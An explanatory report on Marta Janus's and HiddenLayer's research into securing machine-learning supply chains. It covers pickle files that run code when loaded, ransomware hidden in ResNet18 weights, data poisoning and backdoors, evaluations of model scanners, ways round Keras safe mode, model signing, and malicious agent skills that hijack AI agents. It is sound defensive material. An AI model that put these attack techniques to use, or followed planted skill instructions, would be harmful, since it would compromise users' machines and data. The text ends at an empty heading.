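# Marta Janus's advice on securing machine-learning pipelines and the AI supply chain

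## Who is Marta Janus, and why can a model file be dangerous?

Companies and researchers save trained machine-learning models as one or more files and often upload them to public repositories such as Hugging Face, where other people can download them instead of training their own. This sharing has created a new opening for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches victims through a component or supplier they trust. In several common formats, a model file can carry a program that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Marta Janus is among the researchers who showed this in practice, and since 2022 she and her colleagues have published advice for people who make, share and download models.

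Janus came to AI security from malware analysis. She has a master's degree in archaeology, but SC Media's *How Hidden Layer's Marta Janus is safeguarding AI from adversaries* traces her interest in security to a virus that infected her computer in a dormitory at the University of Lodz in Poland. Trying to remove it herself led her to learn about operating systems, network security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). She then became a threat analyst at an anti-virus vendor and spent more than a decade in the field. She now works at HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that dates from March 2022 and sells security products for AI systems, including a model scanner. HiddenLayer's research team page, *Advancing the Science of AI Security*, gives her title as Principal Security Researcher. Her advice reflects her background, since much of it applies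 routine software precautions to models.

### From training data to the user's machine

Most teams can't gather enough training data themselves, so they get the rest from data providers or sharing sites. In an attack called data poisoning, someone who can write to those sources plants examples that teach the model something false. A team may not notice the poisoning until late in the process, according to HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Threats* (2023).

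Training needs software as well as data. Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow rely on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who downloaded the experimental nightly build of PyTorch for Linux also received a malicious package called torchtriton. An attacker had uploaded it to Python's public package index under the name of a genuine PyTorch component. The package collected SSH keys, password files and command histories. The attacker claimed to be a researcher, which HiddenLayer found hard to reconcile with what the package took.

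Next, someone builds the finished product and publishes it. An attacker who controls the build machine controls everything that goes out to customers, as the SolarWinds attackers did when they compromised a widely used IT management product. Once the model is in a public repository, an attacker can try to replace it or can upload a different one under a name that a hurried user will mistake for the original. *Malice in Chains*, by Janus, Bonner and Wickens, lists this use of lookalike names among its hazards. The model then reaches the user's machine, which tends to be a good target because machine-learning environments often have access to training data, other models and cloud storage. Even after deployment, an intruder can tamper with the model or with the predictions it returns.

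Most of the weak points in the machine-learning supply chain are already familiar from open-source software. In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues diagram the path of an open-source software package and mark eight points of attack on it with letters. They then diagram the path of an open model using the same eight letters, with training in place of the build step and a model in place of the package.

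An altered model can do two kinds of harm, and only the first closely resembles what ordinary malicious software does. It can attack the computer that loads it, or it can leave the computer alone and give wrong answers, for instance through a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Janus (2025), in *AI Security Landscape*, distinguished code injected into a model file from backdoors in the model's own structure, which are harder to detect. The two can overlap. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes a technique in which code in the file runs at loading time and corrupts the model, so that the eventual victims are the people who use the model's output.

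### Why loading a file can run code

Nearly all the data in a model file is weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Each unit, or neuron, in a neural network computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where x₁, x₂, … are its inputs, w₁, w₂, … are its weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is a fixed function. ResNet18, a small image-recognition model, has about 44 megabytes of weights and biases. On their own, these are only numbers, and reading them from a disk should be no more dangerous than opening a spreadsheet without macros.

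The danger comes from how software rebuilds a model from its file. To save a model, a program serializes it, turning its structure and numbers into a string of bytes that another program can later use to rebuild it. Both programs follow a set of rules called the serialization format. When Janus and her colleagues examined PyTorch's default format in 2022, it was a ZIP archive containing the weights in plain blocks and a small pickle file that described how to reassemble them.

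Pickle is Python's built-in serialization format, and it can store complex objects as well as plain values. Python may have to call a function to rebuild a complex object, so a pickle file must be able to specify function calls. This makes the file a short program, which the loader runs one instruction at a time. In *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022) count about 70 possible instructions, most of which only arrange values in memory. They identify four that matter for security. Three can import any Python class or module by name, and the fourth calls what the loader has just imported, with arguments that also come from the file.

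Pickle itself does not restrict which functions a file can name. The loader will call a function that runs a command on the computer just as it calls the harmless one that rebuilds a block of weights. The call happens during loading, before the model is used to make any predictions. Users cannot simply refuse every file that contains function calls, because legitimate PyTorch files of this type need them to rebuild their weights.

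None of this was a secret in 2022. Python's documentation carries a red warning against loading pickles from untrusted sources, and Tom Bonner, one of Janus's co-authors, told CyberWire's *Can ransomware turn machines against us?* (2023) that it had been there for about ten years. Data scientists went on downloading and loading pickled models anyway. (Some other formats can run code too, by different routes. Hugging Face designed its Safetensors format so that it has no means of doing so.)

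### The ransomware demonstration

On 6 December 2022, Wickens, Janus and Bonner published an attack that took the weakness to what Bonner called its logical extreme. They started with a ResNet18 model already trained to sort pictures into a thousand classes. They hid a working copy of the ransomware Quantum, first seen in August 2021, among the model's weights. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. They then put instructions in the pickle to find, reassemble and start the hidden program. When PyTorch loaded the model on their Windows test machine, the ransomware ran. Demonstrations of this sort usually open the calculator, but Wickens and colleagues chose ransomware because they wanted the people responsible for security in companies to take notice.

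Data can be hidden in a network's weights because the network tolerates tiny errors in them. In their example, a weight of −0.0078125 becomes roughly −0.0078127, a change of about three parts in 100,000. With changes that small, ResNet18's largest layer alone can hold 2.4 megabytes of foreign data. To support the claim that a model still does its job afterward, they cite an earlier paper, *EvilModel*, which hid malware in neural networks.

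For a defender, the code in the pickle matters more than the malware in the weights. The malware only makes the weights slightly wrong until other code extracts it, and in this attack the pickle supplied that code. A user who prevents code from running at load time therefore stops the attack without having to find the payload, which is hard to detect. The team's statistical tests on the weights had what they called "limited success", mostly with the simplest payloads. They recommended looking for the code that runs at load time instead.

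The demonstration is strong evidence that the attack is feasible. It ran from end to end on a widely used library, and most of its parts were already public. Bonner told CyberWire that the skill it required was "actually quite low". The demonstration gives no evidence of how often such attacks happen, because the only victim was a test machine. The claim that security products would miss the attack is only partly supported. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning is the New Launchpad for Ransomware*, the company's summary of the work, describes the technique as "currently undetected by many cybersecurity vendors" but names none of them, so a reader cannot tell how wide the gap was.

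### Malicious pickles in public repositories

Several people wrote to ask whether anyone was actually doing this. Two weeks later, on 20 December, HiddenLayer replied with *Pickle Files* (2022), an analysis of three malicious files that had turned up in public repositories in January, July and November of that year. It linked them to Cobalt Strike, Mythic and Metasploit respectively, toolkits that both professional security testers and criminals use to control a computer after a break-in. When loaded, each file would start a small program that contacted a remote server.

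Attackers and legitimate testers use the same tools, so it is hard to tell what the files were for. HiddenLayer admits that it cannot be entirely sure they were used in real attacks. It argues that they did not come from legitimate testing, since the server addresses inside them also appear in other malware. This is decent circumstantial evidence. But Mythic had added a module for packing its software into pickled models in August 2022, and HiddenLayer itself takes this as a sign that some testers were already trying out the method.

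These files also differ from the ransomware demonstration. In the listings HiddenLayer printed, each pickle holds only a script, with no weights or network. One of the files was named favicon.ico, the usual name for a website's icon. The files are good evidence that somebody was using the pickle format to deliver malware, but not that anybody had slipped malware into a working model and passed it off as genuine.

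HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023) described hijacked models that open a connection through which an outsider can control the machine. It listed security evaluation among the purposes of the hijacked models the team had investigated. The company also found a booby-trapped model in another format, uploaded to the malware-checking site VirusTotal on Christmas Day 2022. It only printed the word "INFECTED", and HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023) attributes it to a researcher who was probably testing anti-virus products. The early finds therefore include both attacks and experiments, and outsiders cannot tell how many there were of each.

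Later sources state more firmly that real attacks occur, but they give little better information about how many. Meiklejohn and colleagues state in their abstract that attackers have already exploited some of the supply-chain risks of open models. In announcing its annual threat report, HiddenLayer (2026) said that malware in public model and code repositories was the most commonly reported source of AI-related breaches, at 35%. HiddenLayer sells protection against such malware, and its figure comes from a survey of 250 IT and security leaders. The figure combines model repositories with code repositories, and 31% of the organisations could not say whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past year. It reflects what security managers report and is a poor guide to how many model files are malicious.

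### The texts and who signed them

Janus nearly always publishes with colleagues. Her regular co-authors are Bonner and Eoin Wickens, both researchers at HiddenLayer. She has since extended the argument beyond models with Jim Simpson, an intelligence analyst there. Their paper, *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026), covers agent skills, which are shareable packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an AI agent how to do a task. The following signed texts cover defence in the most detail.

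| Date | Text | Signed by | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | Post on the ransomware demonstration (Wickens and colleagues) | Wickens, Janus, Bonner | Load downloaded models only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Producers should choose a safer format and consider signing their models. |
| 21 March 2024 | *Malice in Chains*, conference talk (Janus and colleagues) | Janus, Bonner, Wickens | Sign models cryptographically, check their integrity, evaluate their security. |
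| 24 April 2025 | *AI Security Landscape*, conference talk (Janus) | Janus | Design security in from the start instead of fixing faults afterwards. |
| 11 June 2026 | Post on agent skills (Janus and Simpson) | Janus, Simpson | Vet skills before publication, sign the whole package, run skills in a sandbox. |

Janus gave both talks at CanSecWest, a security conference. The 2024 slides end with their three measures listed only as headings, so the reasoning has to come from the rest of the talk and its published abstract, where the advice is to treat machine-learning artifacts with the same caution as any other software. Bonner and Janus repeated the talk on 28 June 2024 in Lisbon, at a conference of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. *Sleeping With One AI Open* (Wickens and Janus, 2023), an earlier talk, was a general introduction to attacks on AI.

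Several HiddenLayer posts on the same subject have no byline, including the report on the three pickle files and the January 2023 guide to the pipeline. Janus may have contributed to them, but this report treats them as HiddenLayer's statements and credits the company with any advice that goes beyond the texts she signed.

The same caution applies to the annual threat reports. The announcement of the 2026 edition quotes Janus but does not say who wrote the report. Her remark is about a different danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text an AI system reads. She argues that once agents can browse the web and execute code, prompt injection "becomes an operational security risk with direct paths to system compromise".

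## How should a model file be checked, and which formats are safer?

A malicious pickle does its damage when someone loads it, so it has to be checked without being loaded. This is possible because a pickle is a list of instructions, which a program can read without carrying them out. Python includes a tool that prints them. In their 2024 talk, Janus and colleagues showed the tool's output for two files. The instructions in the harmless file create an empty dictionary, add an entry made of two pieces of text, and stop. The instructions in the other file, which came from a hijacked ResNet18, import a Python function that runs any text as code and call it on a line of text.

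A model scanner does this reading automatically. It unpacks the archive, finds the pickle inside and decodes the instructions one by one, recording every function or class the file would import and whether the file then calls it. It then compares those names with a list.

A scanner with a blocklist raises an alarm when it finds a name its developers know to be dangerous, and lets everything else through. An allowlist lets through only names the developers consider harmless. A blocklist therefore misses any attack that uses a function nobody thought to list, and Python and its machine-learning packages contain many functions that can end up running a command. An allowlist stops those attacks, but it also rejects legitimate models that need something unusual. According to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), scanners for pickle files mostly use blocklists. Restricted loaders, which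 check each name while loading the model and refuse any that is not on the list, typically use allowlists.

### Why look for code instead of hidden data?

Wickens and colleagues called scanning for code execution "the best approach" after their statistical tests on the weights gave disappointing results. One test measured entropy, or how unpredictable a string of bits is, and the other used Z-scores, which show how far a value lies from the average. The tests often failed when the hidden data was encrypted.

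The arithmetic shows why. ResNet18's largest layer has 2,359,296 weights. If an attacker overwrites the last 3 bits of each one, the layer can hold

2,359,296 × 3 ÷ 8 = 884,736 bytes,

or about 885 kB, and the file does not grow. Each weight takes up 32 bits, of which 23 store its fraction. Changing the last 3 bits therefore shifts a weight by at most 7 ÷ 2²³ of its value, which is less than one part in a million. In a trained network those last bits already look random. Encrypted data looks random too, so after the swap a test for randomness has almost nothing to find. A plain script is easier to spot because text has regular patterns. In 2024 Janus and her co-authors added that hidden data is very hard to detect without the original model to compare against.

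Code that runs at load time is harder to disguise, because the pickle has to name the functions it calls. But a scan of the model file would not find the code that extracts the hidden data if that code came in a separate script.

The 2022 team also found limits to scanning. They ran Fickling, a free pickle scanner from Trail of Bits, on an unmodified ResNet18 file and got three warnings about calls that could execute arbitrary code, but PyTorch normally uses those calls to rebuild a model's weights. A user who sees the same warnings on every PyTorch file will probably stop reading them. When the team added a malicious instruction that used a well-known function, Fickling gave a fourth, much stronger warning. When they switched to a less familiar function from Python's standard library, it gave only the original three. They reported the gap to Fickling's developers before publishing. They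 also released a detection rule, but it searches for the names of known command-running functions, so it can miss functions that aren't on its list.

### How well do scanners work?

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle models. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran more tools on this collection. They also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. The table combines both teams' results. For a restricted loader, a false alarm means it refused to load a harmless model.

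| Tool | How it works | Caught, of 84 malicious | False alarms, of 252 harmless | Caught, of 41 found live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | Blocklist | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | Mainly allowlist | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Allowlist while loading | 84 | 95 | Not tested |
| PickleBall | Allowlist made for each library | 84 | 51 | Not tested |
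| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches it | 47 | 0 | 41 |

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, and Ali and Case built ModelShield. ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because the 41 models counted there are the ones it found.

The blocklist scanners did well on the 84 known examples, but ModelScan and PickleScan did much worse on fresh uploads. Their lists lacked several functions the new files called, and neither could open some of the file types. One of the 41 was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2. It stayed up for three days undetected by Hugging Face's scanners and had 108 downloads when ModelShield flagged it. Checking the file size would have helped, because the weights should have taken up about 300 MB and the file was 10.2 kB.

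Fickling's odd row partly reflects how the testers ran it. Ali and Case found that it could not parse PyTorch's archives. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, tested it on nearly the same collection, where it missed no malicious models but rejected 96 of 254 harmless ones. They probably used Fickling's load-time protection. They also questioned the labels, since 18 of the "malicious" files do little more than print a message. After they reclassified 21 files as harmless and dropped a few others, ModelScan missed 5 of 59 malicious models and flagged 35 of 275 harmless ones. The exact rates therefore depend on what counts as malicious, but ModelScan still makes both kinds of error.

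False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than the table suggests. A quarter of the models in the test collection are malicious, while Digregorio and colleagues found only 23 malicious files among 77,974 from Hugging Face. When Ali and Case ran the four scanners in the table's first four rows on 10,000 of the live models, they got 565 flags between them. Manual inspection confirmed 8. That is about 70 flags to look into for each malicious model, and few teams will keep that up. (ModelShield caught 5 of the 8, so the live total of 41 is probably too low.)

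Hugging Face shows its users a single label that combines the results of several scanners. To test this label, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, uploaded 11 files with the company's permission. Of the seven harmful files, four were labelled "Unsafe", two were labelled "Safe", and one never received a label. The two labelled "Safe" were in Skops, a format that Hugging Face had introduced as a secure way to share models but that none of its scanners supported. Two of the four harmless files were labelled "Unsafe". Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, but the test shows that a file can be labelled "Safe" when no scanner supports its format.

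HiddenLayer sells a model scanner, so it profits when people follow the advice to scan. None of these tests included its product, and they give no reason to prefer it to a free one. They do support a modest version of the advice. Scanners that look for code find many real malicious models, including some in a public repository, and the statistical tests have no comparable record. But a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe. On the shared test collection, the restricted loaders stopped every attack and the blocklist scanners did not. Ali and Case recommend combining scanners with tools that monitor a model as it runs, because ModelShield misses code that never activates during the test. Wickens and colleagues told users to load downloaded models in a sandbox as well as scan them.

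### Which formats can run code?

Publishers can avoid much of this trouble by not using pickle. Wickens and colleagues advised them to consider which storage formats are free of deserialization flaws, the kind that let a file do harm while software rebuilds the model from it. Their 2022 article marked each common format yes or no for code execution, but some of those answers had changed by the 2024 talk.

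| Format | Could it run code? (2022) | Assessment in the 2024 talk |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | Yes, through four of its instructions |
| HDF5, used by Keras | Yes | Yes, through Lambda layers |
| SavedModel, used by TensorFlow | No | Not directly, but it can read and write files |
| ONNX, shared by many frameworks | Yes | None known, but it has a path flaw |
| Safetensors | No | No |

A Keras model saved in HDF5 can include a Lambda layer, which can hold any Python code, so HDF5 has much the same problem as pickle.

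SavedModel stores a model as a graph of operations for TensorFlow to carry out, and TensorFlow has operations that read files, write files and list the contents of folders. A malicious model could read a secret and return it as part of a prediction, or write a harmful program to the disk for something else to start later. The "no" of 2022 was right about arbitrary code, but a publisher who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that SavedModel was safe. Digregorio and colleagues' 2026 tests included four attacks that other researchers had built from ordinary TensorFlow operations. One sent a private file to an outside server, and another gave the attacker remote access to the machine. All four started after the model had loaded, when the user asked it for a prediction.

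ONNX moved in the other direction. The talk's slides report no code execution "so far" but do not explain the earlier "yes". They describe a directory traversal flaw, in which a path written in the file leads the software out of the model's folder to files elsewhere on the disk. Digregorio and colleagues (2025) consider arbitrary code execution unlikely because ONNX models can normally use only a limited set of predefined operations, though this limit also makes the format less useful for training.

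The rating for Safetensors remained "no". The format has very few operations for an attacker to misuse, and Kellas and colleagues note that it has been through independent security audits. The 2024 talk showed an attack on the online service that converts other files to Safetensors, but the weakness was in the service, not the format.

### Safer loading in PyTorch and Keras

Users can't always choose the format, so PyTorch offers a weights-only setting, which still reads pickle files but permits only a short list of functions and data types. It first appeared in version 1.13, in November 2022, when users had to switch it on. Two years later the developers announced in PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* that it would become the default from version 2.6, because ordinary pickle loading is "inherently unsafe".

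The setting blocked all 84 malicious models in the test collection. It also blocked 95 harmless ones, all from four software libraries, and loaded every model from the other twelve. Kellas and colleagues then looked at 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed something the setting does not permit. Users of those models have to extend the list of what it permits or turn the protection off, and some libraries turn it off for them. Flair, a text-processing library, turns it off to load its own models.

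The loader has also had flaws. In PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run commands even with the weights-only setting on, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute that rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Users who had switched the setting on by hand were therefore exposed until they installed 2.6.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a January entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes how a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code in versions before 2.10.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in one of its Linux releases as vulnerable. Anyone who relies on the weights-only setting should also check the PyTorch version.

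Keras has had more trouble with its safe mode, which is on by default and blocks Lambda layers that contain code. The newer Keras format describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain text format that cannot run anything by itself. But Keras turns that text into Python objects, and in 2025 Digregorio and colleagues found that a file could make Keras call functions unrelated to neural networks by naming them. The developers added an allowlist of trusted modules in version 3.9. The researchers got around it by misusing functions inside Keras itself, and the developers tightened the checks again. The researchers also found that Keras silently ignored safe mode when it loaded an older HDF5 file. Version 3.11.3 fixed this. In 2026 they reported another way past safe mode, through a layer that loads a separate SavedModel. The Keras team confirmed the problem, which it already knew about.

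During these exchanges, Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code," the team wrote. Users still seem to trust safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models how comfortable they would be running a short Keras script. The average answer rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the script had safe mode on. The sample is small, but the name "safe mode" clearly made people more comfortable.

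The 2022 advice on formats still stands, but all this complicates it. Whether a file is safe depends on what the format can express and how the software rebuilds the model from it. Safetensors is relatively safe because it can express so little. A format that can describe a whole model flexibly needs a loader that checks everything, and the Keras developers have had to fix theirs several times.

### How widely is Safetensors used?

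In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues counted formats in the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle model, and 21% contained only pickle models. People downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Repositories with both pickle and Safetensors versions had 1.7 billion monthly downloads, though nobody can tell from that total which version people loaded.

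The figures are more than a year and a half old, and the balance may have shifted since. Pyrastra's *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*, a post on a small blog, reports that Hugging Face's main libraries now use Safetensors by default and that the project has joined the PyTorch Foundation. Developers of large language models had mostly switched by 2025, and Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 all appeared in Safetensors. But Kellas and colleagues noticed that people who adapt such models often upload an extra pickle file containing their training settings, so a user who sees Safetensors weights in a repository should still check its other files.

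### What does a safe weight format leave exposed?

The weights in a Safetensors file need a program to apply them. For a standard design, that program is already in a library the user has installed. A model with a new design often comes with its own Python files, which the user has to let the library download and run. Hugging Face's Transformers library calls this setting "trust remote code". The files then run with the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts, whatever format the weights are in.

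Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. These repositories include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, and users created 4,898 new ones in April 2025 alone. Bandit, one of several code-checking tools the researchers ran on the files, found possible security weaknesses in 7.7% of the repositories, mostly minor error-handling faults. A search for known malware patterns produced mainly harmless matches, such as file types. There is therefore little sign that attackers are using this route on a large scale, but a scanner that reads only the model file would not detect such an attack.

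Weights can also contain a backdoor, which no file format prevents. Asking the user before running custom code is at least a simple precaution. PyTorch Hub, a service that loads models straight from code repositories, used to print a warning and run the code anyway. Since version 2.11, according to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, PyTorch asks for explicit confirmation before it runs code from a repository not on the trusted list.

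## How can teams verify where models and agent skills come from, and limit what they can reach?

Even when a model passes a scan and uses a safe format, users can't be sure who made it or whether someone swapped it before it reached them. In 2022 Wickens and colleagues advised producers to consider signing their models so that users could detect tampering and corruption. Little had changed by March 2024, when Janus and colleagues listed missing signatures and integrity checks among the ways machine learning lagged behind on security. Their talk closed with three measures: signing, integrity checks and security evaluation. The first two go together in practice, because properly checking a signature includes checking that the files are intact. Security evaluation is still needed to deal with models that are correctly signed but harmful.

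### How signing works

Signing depends on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number (256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice). Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The publisher also needs a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have.

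1. The publisher computes the hash H(file) of every file in the model's folder.
2. The publisher writes the file names and hashes into a list, M.
3. The publisher signs the list, s = Sign(private key, M), and ships M and s with the model.
4. The user checks s against M with the public key. If this succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly this list.
5. The user checks that the key belongs to the expected publisher.
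6. The user hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with M, and loads the model only if everything matches.

NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue with one signature over the whole collection instead of signing each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases.

Step 5 is the difficult one because the user needs a reliable way to learn who owns each key. The signing software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) accepts ordinary key pairs and certificates. It also works with Sigstore, a free service that ties signatures to accounts people already have. The publisher logs in, for example with a work email address. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a temporary key, and records the signature in a public log. Because the key is temporary, the publisher has no long-term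 key to lose. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the example command for checking a model specifies both the signer's expected identity and the login service that should have confirmed it.

### What a signature catches

If an attacker alters a model after its publisher has signed it, the file's hash no longer matches the list, and a user who checks will refuse to load it. This works only for files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that teams commonly sign only part of a release, such as the weights, and leave templates and metadata open to later changes. The attack in that paper goes through those unsigned files, and signing the entire release would prevent it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) covers a similar problem with quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. Rounding changes the file, so the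 original signature no longer covers what the user runs.

A lookalike publisher is harder to catch. In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and told users to run a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but the attackers almost certainly inflated that number, so it is a poor guide to how many victims there were. If the attackers had signed the folder, the signature would have been valid. A user would have caught the fraud only by requiring the signer to be OpenAI at step 5, and only if OpenAI had signed the original.

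If an honest publisher trains a model on poisoned data, signing won't reveal it. Every check will pass because the publisher did sign those files. A provenance record that covered the training data as well as the signer would at least help people trace the problem afterwards. HiddenLayer describes the OpenSSF standard as still "building towards" that, and Meiklejohn and colleagues claim only "a basic notion of integrity" for model signing. To find the poisoning itself, teams have to test how the model behaves.

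### When a trusted name delivers the wrong model

The 2024 talk described an attack on Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service that could let someone impersonate a trusted account. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* gives the full account. Anyone could ask the service to convert any public repository. The service loaded the repository's pickle file in the ordinary way, so a malicious pickle could run code on the service. That code could get the access token for Hugging Face's official conversion bot, and an attacker could use the token to propose changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name.

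The repository's owner still had to accept the change, but owners tended to trust the bot. It had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer confirmed that its own code ran on the live service and could contact an outside server, then stopped without taking the token and warned Hugging Face before publishing. All 42,657 contributions deserved a second look, but HiddenLayer did not show that anyone had used the weakness.

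A signature on the original pickle would not have verified the converted model, because conversion creates a new file with a different hash. An owner who accepted a tampered conversion and then signed the repository would have vouched for the attacker's model. The owner can avoid this by converting the model privately, or by using a program to check that every weight is the same in both versions, since conversion should not change them.

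A model's name can also pass to someone else. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title, and many programs download models by that name alone. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an author deleted an account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old title. If the author had first transferred the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests there until somebody claimed the old name. Users then received the new owner's model, with no interruption to warn them.

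Unit 42 tested this on models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered after their authors had gone. In both cases, the replacement model gave the team remote access to the machine that ran it. The team also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google has scanned daily for abandoned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and blocks their deployment.

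Unit 42 advises developers to pin each model to a particular commit, a saved version of the repository. A commit's identifier is a hash, so someone who takes over the name can't reproduce the old commit with different contents, and the download fails instead of fetching the wrong model. For sensitive uses, Unit 42 recommends keeping a checked copy in storage the team controls. Pinning is the easiest of these measures to adopt today because it needs no cooperation from the publisher, but it works only if the pinned version was good.

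### How many people sign, and how many check?

Janus's colleagues have helped turn the 2022 suggestion into a standard. HiddenLayer worked on version 1.0 of the signing software with Sigstore, OpenSSF and NVIDIA. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) then presented the signing format that June. OMS works with models of any format or size.

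Adoption by publishers is limited. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in NGC. OpenSSF also names Google's Kaggle as a hub that has integrated the standard, but the work it describes there is a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. OpenSSF's examples do not include Hugging Face.

Users have been slower to check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a July study of how companies deliver models to their servers, found that enforcing signatures at download "remains manual". Red Hat ships a tool that can add the check automatically before a model starts on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, but an administrator has to set it up. Because unchecked signatures give no protection, the standard for now mainly helps organisations that already have the staff to enforce it.

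### Limiting what a model can reach

A sandbox limits the damage a harmful model can do if it passes every check. Wickens and colleagues ended their 2022 post by repeating that nobody should load untrusted models on a corporate laptop. Such a laptop usually has saved passwords, company documents and a connection to the internal network. In a sandbox that contained only the model, the ransomware in their demonstration would have had few valuable files to encrypt.

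HiddenLayer extended this to whole teams in its unsigned post of January 2023. HiddenLayer's author page for Eoin Wickens lists the post, so Wickens probably helped to write it. The post includes a video in which a hijacked model steals training data on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform. The data was in a misconfigured cloud store that the model's code could read.

For this theft to succeed, the code has to run, read the store and send the data out. HiddenLayer's advice on access is meant to prevent the reading and sending. Role-based access control gives each person or job only the permissions its role requires, so a job that tests a model can be denied access to customer records. A private network can block connections to outside servers. HiddenLayer also tells teams to restrict access to datasets, wipe the build environment after each build, and remove leftover access tokens,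 which anyone who finds them could otherwise use. It suggests disconnecting models from the internet during training, but warns that an attacker's code can wait until the connection returns. The video shows only that a careless configuration makes the theft easy, not how many teams have one.

The conversion service ran in an isolated container, but the bot's token was in there with the untrusted code, and the container could contact the internet. HiddenLayer built a replica and found that an attacker's changes survived a page reload, so one malicious model could have tampered with the next user's conversion. A sandbox for untrusted models should therefore hold no valuable credentials, have no open internet access, and start afresh for each model.

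Permissions also affected how far Unit 42 got in its tests. On Google's platform, the team gained access to a container with limited scope, but on Microsoft's it obtained the permissions of the machine running the model, which gave it a first foothold in the customer's cloud environment.

A sandbox is more dependable for containing malware than for detecting it, so users should not move a model to a laptop just because it ran in a sandbox without visible problems. The malware in the fake Privacy Filter checked for signs of virtual machines and analysis tools to avoid detection.

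### The same measures for agent skills

An agent follows the plain-language instructions in a skill's main file, SKILL.md, using whatever access the agent has. Janus and Simpson focus on OpenClaw, a popular agent that can run commands directly on its user's computer, and on its official registry, ClawHub. The registry held more than 70,000 skills in June 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account could publish there.

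*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. Many had names resembling those of popular skills, and they installed malware that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. A publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. No marketplace tied skills to a verified identity, so the twelve accounts looked like any other new accounts.

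Janus and Simpson recommend that registries review skills before publication, much as app stores do, instead of waiting for complaints. They want agents to require that a known and trusted publisher has signed the full package. If the signature covered only SKILL.md, an attacker could leave that file unchanged and replace a script it tells the agent to run. Skills should run in a sandbox by default, with access only to chosen folders and known network addresses. Companies should add their own scanners and lists of permitted commands.

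Their statement that skills "aren't cryptographically signed" has at least one exception. NVIDIA scans its own skills before publishing them and signs them with OMS. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers the whole folder, including scripts, and a strict check should fail if anyone has added an unsigned file. The signature only lets users confirm that they have what NVIDIA reviewed, so they still depend on the quality of that review, and skills are difficult to review well.

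### Why malware scanners miss harmful instructions

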